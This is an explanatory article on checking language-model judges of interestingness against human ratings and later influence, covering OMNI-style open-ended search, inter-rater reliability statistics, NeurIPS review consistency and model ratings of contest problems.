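# Validating language-model judges of interestingness against human ratings and later influence

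## What an interestingness judge does and what its scores can be checked against

An interestingness judge is a language model that is asked whether, or how much, something is interesting. It is mainly used in open-ended search, a process that keeps generating new things without a fixed goal and stores the ones worth building on. These things, called artifacts, can be robot training tasks, puzzles, games, hypotheses, research ideas or papers. Later artifacts are built from stored ones, so each judgment also affects what the search can reach later.

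Researchers validate such a judge by comparing its scores with a standard, something outside the judge that the scores should match, such as human ratings or an artifact's later influence. People have adopted these judges faster than they have checked them. Gangloff (2026) observes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that most current systems rely on a single proxy, such as a formula or a language model's verdict, and that nobody had measured these proxies against the results mathematicians single out.

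### Why open-ended search needs a filter

Most machine learning starts from a target, such as winning a game, but an open-ended system has none and must keep choosing what to try next from an endless supply of possible tasks. One established way to help it choose is to measure learning progress. The system practises tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, so it skips those the agent has mastered or cannot yet do at all.

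Many worthless tasks pass that test. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that spends forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. There are infinitely many such arrangements, and each is learnable. Formulas for novelty or diversity had not solved the problem, because a system rewarded for raising a number tends to find easy ways to raise it, such as producing many trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. *OMNI* proposes asking a language model which tasks are interesting instead. People write constantly about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on that writing should have absorbed the distinction, but this is an assumption that validation has to test.

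### How OMNI turned a verdict into practice time

The main experiment took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft in which an agent gathers wood, stone and ore and makes tools from them. The judge was GPT-3, a model long since superseded. Its instructions were to act as a player who wants to learn "as many different skills as possible" and, given a list of the tasks the agent already did well, to label each remaining task True (interesting) or False (boring). Three worked examples came first. In one, the player can collect wood, and the sample answers mark "collect wood", "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" False but "make stone sword" True.

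The program sorts tasks in rounds. In each round, it adds the unlabeled task with the highest success rate to the interesting set. It then gives GPT-3 that set as the list of things the agent does well, and GPT-3 marks which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison. With "collect wood" in the set, GPT-3 marks "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring, and the next task to enter might be "place table". The rounds continue until every task has a label. The labels are always relative to what the agent can already do, and the program recomputes them as the agent improves.

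Each task *t* then gets a sampling weight:

w(t) = s(L(t)) × m(t), where m(t) is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

L(t) is learning progress. To compute it, the program keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate *p*, one slower than the other, applies f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1) to both, and takes the absolute difference. The function f stretches the low end of the scale, so a rise from 0 to 10% success counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. The function s standardises the result and squashes it into a weight. The program then divides each weight by the total to get probabilities.

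At equal learning progress, the agent practises an interesting task a thousand times as often as a boring one. Wrongly labelling a task boring therefore nearly removes it from practice, whereas the opposite mistake only wastes some practice time. Percentage agreement with people weights both mistakes equally.

### What OMNI tested

Zhang and colleagues labeled the Crafter tasks themselves rather than having people rate them for interest. They counted as interesting the 15 of the game's 22 tasks that are unrelated to survival. They added 90 "boring" tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 coal", and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks on which the agent, by construction, always scored zero. They then counted the tasks the agent could do at least 20% of the time at the end of training. When tasks were chosen at random, the agent learned 3 interesting tasks, or 4 tasks when the boring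 ones were included. When they were chosen by learning progress alone, it learned 9 interesting tasks, or 55 with the boring ones. Adding GPT-3's filter to learning progress raised these totals to 14 and 82.

The filter clearly helps the agent, but there is less evidence that GPT-3 shares human judgements of interest. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with an "oracle", a hand-written filter that gives the 15 tasks a weight of 1 and everything else 0.001, and found the resulting learning almost indistinguishable. But the oracle encodes the researchers' own labels, and the worked examples in GPT-3's prompt had already presented repeats of a known task as boring. A variant with compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", is better evidence because the examples in the main prompt contain no compounds. In that variant, the agent learned 96 tasks with GPT-3's filter, 101 with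 the oracle and 67 with learning progress alone.

The filter handled synonyms poorly. The researchers added tasks such as "gather wood", which differ from existing ones only in the verb, and GPT-3 marked them boring. But the agent knew no English and had to learn each phrasing from scratch. Across all tasks, interesting and boring, it learned 307 with the filter, 389 with the oracle and 302 with learning progress alone. The filter still helped on the interesting tasks, where the agent learned 66 with it and 53 with learning progress alone. When the researchers added a note to the prompt that the agent perceives synonymous tasks as completely different, the total across all tasks rose to 393.

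Most people given the original prompt would probably also have called "gather wood" boring. A judge can therefore match human opinion and still misdirect a search if neither the judge nor the people have information about what the learner lacks.

### OMNI-EPIC and the check against the archive

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model invents a task in words, such as kicking a ball into a moving goal, and a second step writes the simulator code for it. The archive of earlier tasks soon grows too large to fit in a prompt, so the model that invents tasks receives only a small part of it. A separate judge, GPT-4o, therefore compares each finished proposal with the archived tasks most similar to it. To find these, an embedding model converts every task's description and code into a vector, and the system retrieves the 10 archived tasks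 whose vectors point in the direction closest to the new task's. GPT-4o then answers Yes or No to whether the new task is interesting compared with those 10. If the answer is No, the system discards the task before any training.

The prompt's standard is low, since a task has to meet only one of five criteria to count as interesting: it is novel compared with the old tasks, it is creative or surprising, it is fun to watch, it is not too easy for the robot, or people would find it useful. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues describe most fully, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected one.

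In the paper's human study, 50 participants watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and said whether the robot had completed the task. Their answers showed 72.7% agreement with the system's automatic success detector. The researchers did not ask whether any task was interesting, so this figure does not measure agreement about interestingness.

The paper's measure of progress also uses a language model. An older measure, ANNECS, counts the environments that were neither too easy nor too hard when the system created them and that the system eventually solved. Faldor and colleagues also required a language model to judge each new task interesting given the tasks already solved. For OMNI-EPIC the old and new counts were the same, which they took as a sign that every learned task was interesting. An equally good explanation is that every task had already passed a model's filter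 before training, so a second check of the same kind had little left to reject.

They measured diversity by projecting the tasks' vectors onto a plane, laying a grid over it and counting occupied cells, which requires no judgment of interestingness. The full system filled significantly more cells than a version that lacked both the final interestingness check and the request for interesting tasks in the prompt of the model that invents tasks. Because both were removed together, the gain cannot be credited to the judge alone. The grid also measures variety, which a collection of dull tasks can have.

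### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, applied the same filter to testing language models. One model, the "scientist", writes tasks that probe another, the "subject". GPT-4o compares each new task with its five nearest neighbours and decides whether it is "interestingly new". When GPT-4o also served as both scientist and subject, 5,000 generations produced 1,330 tasks that passed.

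The human survey was broader than OMNI-EPIC's. Participants with experience of language models answered four questions about each task: whether the instructions made sense and fitted the description, how difficult the task was, whether the model had succeeded, and whether that result surprised them. They judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on success matched the automatic scoring with an F1 of 0.86 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect match scores 1). No question covered whether a task was "interestingly new". The survey also drew its tasks from those the system counted as discoveries, so it did not check the tasks the filter rejected.

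The question about surprise came closest to measuring interest, but participants marked about 37% of tasks as surprising, too many to pick out the striking ones. Lu and colleagues also asked the model to predict which tasks people would find surprising. Its predictions did not consistently match the researchers' view, because it flagged trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers found striking. They report no figure for the mismatch. In the end, they chose the examples by hand.

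When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced the earlier scientist model and GPT-4o remained the judge, 2,873 tasks passed the filter, more than twice as many as before. Lu and colleagues describe these tasks as more abstract and interdisciplinary, and the groups they fall into have labels such as "Quantum-Inspired Linguistic Models and Applications". Sonnet may have written better tasks, or GPT-4o may just as easily favor exotic vocabulary. Human ratings of interest could have helped settle which explanation is right, since the pass rate is the same in either case.

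### Interest and the qualities close to it

Psychologists have long treated interest as more specific than a liking for novelty. Daniel Berlyne, who did his main work in the 1960s and early 1970s, tied curiosity and interest to properties such as novelty, complexity and uncertainty, which depend on what a person already knows or expects. Paul Silvia later argued that people find something interesting when they appraise it as new or complex and also as something they can understand. On Silvia's account, the same proof can interest a specialist but only confuse a beginner.

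In open-ended search, an artifact is interesting in a practical sense if it deserves further attention and is worth keeping. Several other qualities often accompany interestingness, but they can also occur separately.

| Quality | What it concerns | A case where it parts from interest |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Difference from what came before | "Fish chicken pick up rainbow", an example from Zhang and colleagues, is new and useless as a task |
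| Surprise | A gap between expectation and outcome | GPT-4o started from 5, had to add 3, double the result and subtract 4, and answered 10; the error is surprising, the sum is dull |
| Difficulty | The skill or effort a thing demands | Collecting ten diamonds in Crafter is harder than collecting one, and only the single diamond is on the authors' list of interesting tasks |
| Importance | How much depends on it for some purpose | A corrected entry in a table of drug doses may matter greatly and hold nobody's attention |
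| Impact | What others later did with it | A minor lemma can serve in many later proofs without anyone naming it or calling it a main result |

The prompts described above blur these distinctions. OMNI-EPIC's judge may answer Yes for novelty, surprise, difficulty or usefulness alone, so readers can't tell from a Yes which of these it found. Gangloff asked a model to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider a theorem, which is closer to importance. Ratings collected under one wording are a poor check on a judge prompted with another. Asking about related qualities separately partly solves this problem. *A Matter of Interest* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, collected ratings of both interestingness and difficulty from people and models, so readers can check whether a rater is only rewarding hard problems.

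### The standards available

Ratings by lay people are the easiest standard to obtain. They measure what ordinary people find engaging, so they work well for puzzles, games and pictures. They work poorly for specialist artifacts such as conjectures, because a rater who cannot follow a conjecture cannot find it interesting in Silvia's sense.

The form of the question matters. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), people and models answered yes or no to whether an image was interesting. Both said yes to almost every image on which they gave consistent answers. The high agreement was nearly uninformative, because a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about as well. A graded scale or a choice between two artifacts forces raters to distinguish more interesting artifacts from less interesting ones.

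A judge's scores can also be checked against either the average human rating or the spread of ratings. A problem that everyone finds mildly interesting can have the same average as one that half the raters love and half find tedious. *A Matter of Interest* compares the whole distribution of human ratings with each model's distribution. This comparison is more relevant than comparing averages if a search is meant to serve varied tastes.

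Expert ratings move the target to what a trained community considers worth pursuing. They cost more, and they raise the question of which experts. Gangloff makes that question precise. Each evaluator *c*, who may be a person or a group with a common practice, values a result *x* by a weighted sum of its features, such as the length of the statement or the depth of the proof:

I_c(x) = ⟨w_c, φ(x)⟩, with w_c = w_0 + δ_c.

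Here φ(x) is the list of features, and w_c lists the weights *c* gives them. The part w_0 is the average over all evaluators, and δ_c is *c*'s individual taste. A judge that matches one expert may have matched mostly δ_c, so researchers have to measure how much expert raters agree beyond chance before using their ratings as a standard.

Experts also leave traces of their preferences outside surveys. Gangloff used three such traces in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics: theorems that contributors list as main results of a file, theorems on curated lists such as the "100 theorems", and theorems that have a name. The groups barely overlap, with any two sharing only 3% to 10% of their combined theorems. Yet a single set of weights predicts all three almost as well as separate weights do. The traces seem to reflect different parts of a largely common taste, but a judge's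 score will still depend on which trace the researcher picks.

The remaining standard is later influence, or how productive a work proved to be. Researchers can measure it by citations, follow-up work or use in later proofs. It needs no raters, and it comes closest to the goal of open-ended search, which is to find artifacts that lead to others. But it takes years to appear, and it mixes a work's merit with its timing and its authors' reputation. It also differs from expert interest. Gangloff distinguished the attention mathematicians give a theorem from the number of later results that depend on it, and found that knowing this number did not improve predictions of attention once the features of the statement and proof were known.

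A newly generated robot task has no history of influence, so in systems like OMNI-EPIC a judge's scores can in practice be checked only against human ratings or the learning that follows. Ratings collected once may not stay valid. Zhang and colleagues expected any judge to show flaws once a generator was trained to maximize its scores, and they proposed collecting further human evaluations of the generator's output as often as necessary.

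## Measuring how far people agree about what is interesting

Human ratings can serve as a standard only to the extent that people agree with one another. If two people give unrelated scores to the same puzzles, no judge can match both, and a poor match is not evidence against the judge. Researchers therefore measure inter-rater reliability before comparing a judge with people. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different people rate the same artifacts, beyond what chance would produce.

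### Collecting the ratings

The raters should come from the group whose interest the search should serve. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend using experts wherever possible and at least three raters, because two people who disagree leave no majority to compare a judge with. Asking raters how confident they are can also help. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied public reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Their estimates imply that the scores of two confident reviewers of the same 2023 paper correlated at about 0.27, compared with 0.20 for two less confident reviewers.

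Studies usually collect three to five ratings per artifact. Whether that is enough depends on how noisy a single rating is, so a pilot with a few dozen artifacts should come first.

Raters can score each artifact on a scale or choose the more interesting of two. A scale gives more information per answer, and it lets a rater report that everything on offer is dull. But some people are generous and others severe, and a short scale produces many ties. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference with three reviews per paper and a four-level scale, 21% of the papers had exactly the average score at which the acceptance line fell. Paired comparison removes differences in generosity, because every rater must prefer one artifact each time. It shows only an order, though, and it takes many pairs to rank a large set. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which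 finds the scores *s* that best fit

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

Raters should not know who or what made an artifact, how the judge scored it, or how others rated it. Each rater should see the artifacts in a random order, and in paired comparison each artifact should appear equally often on each side. Raters should finish rating before they discuss the artifacts, since discussion makes scores more similar whether or not it improves them.

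Questions of taste have no right answers, so control items can only check attention and consistency. A puzzle with its rules missing identifies raters who are not reading. Repeating a few items without telling raters, ideally some days apart, shows whether they give the same artifact the same score twice.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of artifacts to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read but misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

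κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters each call 95% of 200 images interesting and agree on 91% of them. Both say yes to 181 images, both say no to 1, and they split on 18. By chance alone they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the images, so

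κ = (0.910 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.05.

Each rater found 10 images dull, but they had only one of these in common. The raters may still have been careful, since the set had too few dull images to show much about whether they agree on which images are dull.

Kappa suits two raters who both label every artifact. With more raters, missing ratings or a numerical scale, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

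α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same artifact, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole set. For yes/no labels the difference is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they do not. In the example, alpha is 0.055, almost the same as kappa.

The image study *Visual Interestingness Decoded* paid crowd workers one cent per image to say whether photographs from Flickr were interesting to them, and why. Five people rated each of the 1,000 photographs. At least four of the five agreed on 91.9% of the images, and they judged 99.9% of those interesting. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched the majority on 93.6% of the images with that level of agreement, while answering yes every time would have matched it on 99.9%.

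### The same images in pairs

The researchers then arranged the images in 2,500 random pairs and asked five workers per pair which image was more interesting. They also showed GPT-4o every pair twice, swapping the images the second time. In 36% of pairs, it chose whichever image came second. The researchers dropped these pairs and kept the other 1,599.

In 56.3% of the remaining pairs, at least four of the five people chose the same image. Random choices would produce that much agreement in 37.5% of pairs, so people shared some taste, but not much. GPT-4o picked the majority's image in 66.2% of pairs. Its accuracy was 73.8% when at least four people agreed and 56.5% in the other pairs.

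Paired comparison therefore worked better as a test. A judge that ignores the images scores about 50% on it, and GPT-4o scored clearly above that. But a real search cannot drop the pairs that are difficult for its judge. If GPT-4o's answers on the 36% are counted as guesses, its accuracy over all 2,500 pairs falls to about 60%. Simple alternatives also did fairly well. On the pairs with a consensus, choosing the photograph with more Flickr comments matched people's choice 68.0% of the time, and a model trained on Flickr users' favorites reached 69.6%.

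### The reliability of an average and the noise ceiling

For numerical ratings the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between artifacts. It treats each rating as the sum of an artifact's shared value, the rater's general generosity and a remainder:

ICC = σ²_artifact / (σ²_artifact + σ²_rater + σ²_remainder).

Researchers leave out σ²_rater when only the ranking matters, but they have to include it when the search keeps everything above a fixed score, because a generous rater then changes what is kept. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) fitted this kind of model to about 6,000 review scores from NeurIPS 2014, another leading machine-learning conference. The three variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.46 with σ²_rater included and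 0.50 without it.

When each artifact has *k* ratings from different people, the intraclass correlation can come straight from the spread of the scores:

ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) × MS_within).

MS_between is *k* times the variance of the artifacts' averages, and MS_within is the average variance among the ratings of one artifact.

Split-half correlation measures the reliability of average ratings. The researcher randomly splits the raters in half, averages each half's ratings of every artifact, and correlates the two sets of averages. Because each average uses only half the raters, the correlation *r* understates the reliability of the full group's averages, and the formula 2r / (1 + r) corrects for this. Averaging over many random splits reduces the effect of any one split. The method suits studies with many raters per artifact.

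That correction is a special case of the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

R_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.2, the average of five raters has a reliability of 1.0 / 1.8 = 0.56, and the average of twenty has 4.0 / 4.8 = 0.83.

These figures set the noise ceiling, the best agreement any judge could reach with the ratings. A perfect judge would know exactly the part of the average that raters share, but it could not predict the leftover noise. R_k is the shared part's portion of the variance, and a correlation is the square root of such a portion, so

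noise ceiling = √R_k.

A perfect judge could therefore correlate at most 0.75 with the average of five such raters and 0.91 with the average of twenty. Dividing a judge's observed correlation by this maximum estimates its correlation with the shared opinion. For a judge that correlates at 0.50 with the average of five raters, the estimate is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67.

A single rater falls far below the ceiling. At a reliability of 0.2, one rater's scores correlate only √(0.2 × 0.56) = 0.33 with the average of five others. A judge with a correlation of 0.40 would therefore predict that average better than a typical rater does, but its correlation would still be little more than half that of a perfect judge.

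With a fixed number of ratings, having more people rate each artifact means rating fewer artifacts. A researcher with 1,000 ratings could have five people rate each of 200 artifacts or twenty people rate each of 50. If the judge's true correlation with shared opinion is 0.6, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 0.08 with 200 artifacts and 0.11 with 50. Rating more artifacts is therefore better for testing whether a judge agrees with people in general, while getting more ratings per artifact is better for finding out which particular artifacts people find interesting.

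### How far experts agree about research

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence organized the first experiment, in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat from 2021. The 2021 reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

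| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed about acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance at the same acceptance rates | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation of the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

A different committee would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The 2021 disagreement rate is slightly too low because it includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and counts them as agreements. Without those papers, the rate rises to 26.6%.

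Acceptance depends on rigor and clarity as well as interest. The choice of papers for talks is a closer measure of interestingness, since the organizers also considered appeal to a broad audience, but the two committees hardly agreed on it. One committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other recommended 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

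Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse to the committee correlations also gives an estimate of how reliable a single review is. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, found from public records that NeurIPS papers in 2021 usually had four reviews. With four reviews per committee, the 2021 correlation gives a reliability of about 0.26. The 2014 correlation, with three reviews per committee, gives about 0.29. Both are well below the 0.50 that Cortes and Lawrence obtained from the spread of scores within papers.

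Discussion probably explains part of the gap. At ICLR 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues found that two reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.15 before the authors' replies and the reviewers' discussion, and at 0.33 afterwards. At NeurIPS 2021, the average scores of two separate committees correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Reviewers who discuss a paper move closer to each other, but hardly closer to reviewers outside the discussion. For 24 papers in 2021, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts, so a researcher with access to only one committee would have recorded perfect agreement on those papers.

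Reliability also depends on how much the rated items vary. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two first readings of an ICLR paper fell from 0.27 in the 2023 round to 0.19 in the 2027 round, whose reviews came out in late 2026. Through 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but papers' scores had become more alike, so the same amount of disagreement lowered the correlation. An open-ended search can create the same problem if it filters out dull artifacts, because the remaining ones cover a narrower range. Researchers should measure reliability on artifacts like those the judge will compare.

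Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of the 2014 papers. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.16, for a separate yes/no question about whether the work could have a major impact. It was highest, at 0.25, for reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier both to review and to cite.

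Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among these, quality scores and citations correlated at 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

Some of this weakness is statistical. The conference selected papers largely on their scores, so scores vary less among accepted papers, which lowers any correlation with them. The ratings are also noisy. The two committees' answers to the impact question correlated at only 0.27, so one committee's answers can correlate with any other measure at no more than about √0.27 = 0.52. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation from 0.16 to roughly 0.31, which is still modest. Expert ratings and later citations are different standards, and a judge could do well on one and poorly on the other.

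### Disagreement from error and from taste

A rater may give an unusual score because they were tired, misread a rule or clicked the wrong score. Averaging suits this kind of disagreement because independent errors cancel and the average approaches the score that careful raters would have given.

Raters may also disagree because their tastes differ. If half of them give a logic puzzle 7 out of 7 and half give it 1, the average is 4, a rating nobody gave. Adding raters makes that average more precise, but it still doesn't describe any of them. The Spearman–Brown formula counts all disagreement between raters as noise, so twenty raters in the earlier example have a reliability of 0.83 whether they disagree because of carelessness or taste.

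Hidden repeats, in which people rate the same items again without being told, can separate personal taste from error. Suppose different people's ratings correlate at 0.2, but each person's ratings correlate at 0.7 with their own ratings a month later. Then about 20% of the variation is shared opinion, 50% is stable personal taste and 30% is error. A judge that predicted only shared opinion could correlate at most √0.2 ≈ 0.45 with one person's ratings, while one that also predicted that person's taste could reach √0.7 ≈ 0.84.

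No reviewer in the NeurIPS data rated the same paper twice, so taste can't be separated from error in the "subjective" half of the variation that Cortes and Lawrence report. A survey of NeurIPS authors by Beygelzimer and colleagues provides some evidence that taste plays a part. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about the papers' relative merits about a third of the time, and they are very unlikely to have misread their own work.

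When raters' tastes differ, researchers can report results separately for each group or compare the full spread of ratings, as the study of mathematics problems did. Asking a model to imitate different people may not reproduce these differences. In the image study, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as men or women of two age ranges from North America or Africa. All eight personas gave the same answer on each of the 116 pairs that remained after the researchers dropped those in which the order of the images decided the answer.

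### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Language models are often more consistent than people. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising and evaluating papers, reports that committees of language models agreed with one another more than the human committees at NeurIPS had. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would also agree if both accepted papers by the number of references, and both would be wrong. They add that inconsistent errors can be better than consistent ones because the same kind of paper does not lose every time. In a search with a single judge, the same kind of candidate can lose every time.

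The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues asks instead whether a model represents a group of raters at least as well as one of its members does. It has four steps:

1. Leave out one rater. For each artifact, measure how close the model's rating is to those of the remaining raters, and how close the left-out rater's is. Closeness is the share of matching labels, or the root-mean-square difference for numbers.
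2. Compute ρ_f, the share of artifacts on which the model is at least as close as the left-out rater, and ρ_h, the share on which the rater is at least as close as the model. Ties count toward both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
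4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

For example, suppose three people rate a game 2, 3 and 6, and the model rates it 3. When the third rater is left out, the model wins because its 3 is much closer to the other two ratings than the third rater's 6 is. When the second rater is left out, the model ties with that rater because both gave 3.

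The test usually needs 50 to 100 artifacts. Calderon and colleagues applied it to ten datasets, including summaries, restaurant reviews and skin lesions. On nine of them, at least one model passed with the right prompt. None of the tasks concerned interestingness.

Passing can mean little when ratings are lopsided. In one dataset, people rating whether summaries were consistent with their source gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model, passed on this question, apparently because it also gave the top score very often, but its ratings across the whole dataset correlated only 0.12 with people's. The yes/no image ratings have the same problem.

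When raters agree poorly on numerical ratings, a judge that gives every artifact the average score can pass the test. If raters use the scale alike and their scores have variance σ² and correlate at *r*, the expected squared difference between two raters is 2σ²(1 − r), or 1.6σ² at r = 0.2. Between a rater and this judge, it is only σ². With three raters, normally distributed scores and r = 0.2, the judge would be closer to the other two raters than the left-out rater is on about 62% of artifacts, and would pass given enough artifacts. Calderon and colleagues warn that the test is less reliable when raters agree poorly, and ask researchers to report human agreement alongside the result. For interestingness, researchers should also report the judge's correlation with each artifact's average human rating, which would reveal a judge that gives constant scores.

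A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), repeatedly draws a random sample of artifacts with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per artifact with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes only if the samples show, with statistical confidence, that any fall in alpha is smaller than 0.1 × (1 − α). With too few artifacts, a model can therefore fail even if alpha does not fall. The test suits crowdwork because the same people need not rate every artifact. The constant judge does worse on this test. At a human alpha of 0.2, it would lower alpha to about 0.1, a loss slightly larger than the permitted 0.08, so it would narrowly fail. At lower levels of human agreement, even random answers can pass, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2.

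That rule would exclude many judgments of taste. In the 20 datasets Omar and colleagues used, human alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and it was below 0.2 in most of those where people chose between generated images, videos or voices. Whether a model passes also depends on which taste is most common among the raters. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, a model that followed the larger group usually passed and one that followed the smaller group rarely did. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test within each group, or using a stricter version that also fails a model for making ratings too uniform.

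With a default prompt, the 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. All eleven models tested on the sentiment of restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion. People agreed moderately on that dataset, with an alpha of 0.31, and replacing one person with a model lowered alpha to 0.18 or less.

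## Comparing the judge with people on puzzles and games

Researchers have compared models with people on school contest problems and on simple board games. Several models predicted people's average ratings fairly well, but most did not reproduce the range of individual ratings.

### Ratings of contest problems

For *A Matter of Interest*, researchers recruited 63 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The researchers took eight problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, a set of school contests, and wrote a variant of each by changing the numbers, adding or removing a step, or making the wording ambiguous. In one problem, a boy counts backward by sevens from 100, and the solver has to find his tenth number. The variant changes "tenth" to "fifth".

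Each participant saw one version of each problem. Everyone also saw the same two control problems. The negative control was "What is 28 + 13?" and the positive control was a system of equations. After thinking for at least a minute, participants rated each problem from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty. They could interpret interest however they wished. The researchers excluded anyone who rated the negative control above 90 for interest.

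Twelve models received similar instructions and rated each of the 18 problems 20 times. The squared correlation (R²) between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, with Mistral's models scoring highest. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so this ranking may not hold for current ones.

### Whether the best model reaches the human ceiling

The paper reports a noise ceiling of 0.72, which would put the best model's score above the maximum possible. This figure is the square of a split-half correlation, and the paper mentions no correction for the half-sized groups.

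An R² of 0.72 means that the two halves correlated at √0.72 = 0.85. The correction gives a reliability of 2 × 0.85 / (1 + 0.85) = 0.92 for the full averages. That is also roughly the R² a perfect judge could reach, and no model in the study reached it. The best model accounts for about 85% of the variation that a perfect judge could explain, and the weakest for about half.

Both figures are uncertain. The paper's 95% interval for the split-half R² is 0.53 to 0.87, which becomes 0.84 to 0.97 after correction. For the R² of 0.78, a standard approximation that treats the 18 problems as independent gives an interval of 0.50 to 0.91. That score is also the highest of twelve models, so it is probably partly due to chance, and the model's true agreement with people may be lower.

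The average human ratings are reliable here because about 31 people rated each version of a problem. Working backward from that reliability with the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of only about 0.26 between any two people's ratings.

### What the control problems do to the correlation

Control problems can inflate a correlation, because nearly any judge will rate "28 + 13" as dull and one extreme point among only 18 can have a large effect.

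Suppose the judge's and people's averages correlate at ρ over the 16 ordinary problems. Suppose also that the negative control lies *d* standard deviations below the mean of those problems on both scales, and the positive control lies equally far above it. The correlation over all 18 problems is then

r = (8ρ + d²) / (8 + d²).

If ρ is 0.6 and *d* is 3, the correlation rises to 0.81, and R² rises from 0.36 to 0.66. Even a judge whose ratings didn't correlate with people's on the ordinary problems would reach an R² of 0.28. If only the sum stands out, R² rises less, from 0.36 to 0.54.

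These distances are illustrative, but the controls clearly make the judge look better. They also raise the agreement between the two halves of the human sample, which is the ceiling for the judge's score. Researchers should use control problems to check the raters, then exclude those problems from the correlation.

Some of the 18 problems are variants of one another. A judge that rates one version of the counting problem correctly will probably rate the other correctly too, so the 18 problems contain less information than 18 unrelated ones. If they are equivalent to only 10 unrelated ones, the interval around 0.78 widens to between 0.33 and 0.94.

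### Difficulty as a confounder

Harder contest problems are often more interesting, so a judge that mainly measures difficulty can still agree with people about interest. Difficulty is then a confounder, a quality that can make the two sets of ratings agree because it is related to both.

In *A Matter of Interest*, the R² between a participant's own ratings of interest and difficulty averaged 0.47. It was between 0.90 and 0.96 for the four models that the paper classes as reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and 0.86 for GPT-5. Among the other models, only Mistral 7B (0.41) and Llama 4 Scout (0.62) were below 0.80.

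The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. The human figure of 0.47 is the mean of correlations calculated separately for each person, from ratings of ten problems. Each model's correlation is calculated from its average ratings over 20 answers, on all 18 problems. Averaging ratings removes random variation and usually strengthens a correlation, so a fairer comparison would use average ratings for both people and models. The correlation also varied widely between people (standard deviation 0.32), so difficulty may have nearly determined interest for some participants and hardly mattered to others.

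Other results also suggest that many models rate interest and difficulty on almost the same scale. Most models outside the Mistral family matched people better on difficulty than on interest. Most of the Mistral models did the opposite, although in two of the three, interest and difficulty ratings were almost as closely linked as in the reasoning models. The single scale those two models use may be closer to what people call interest.

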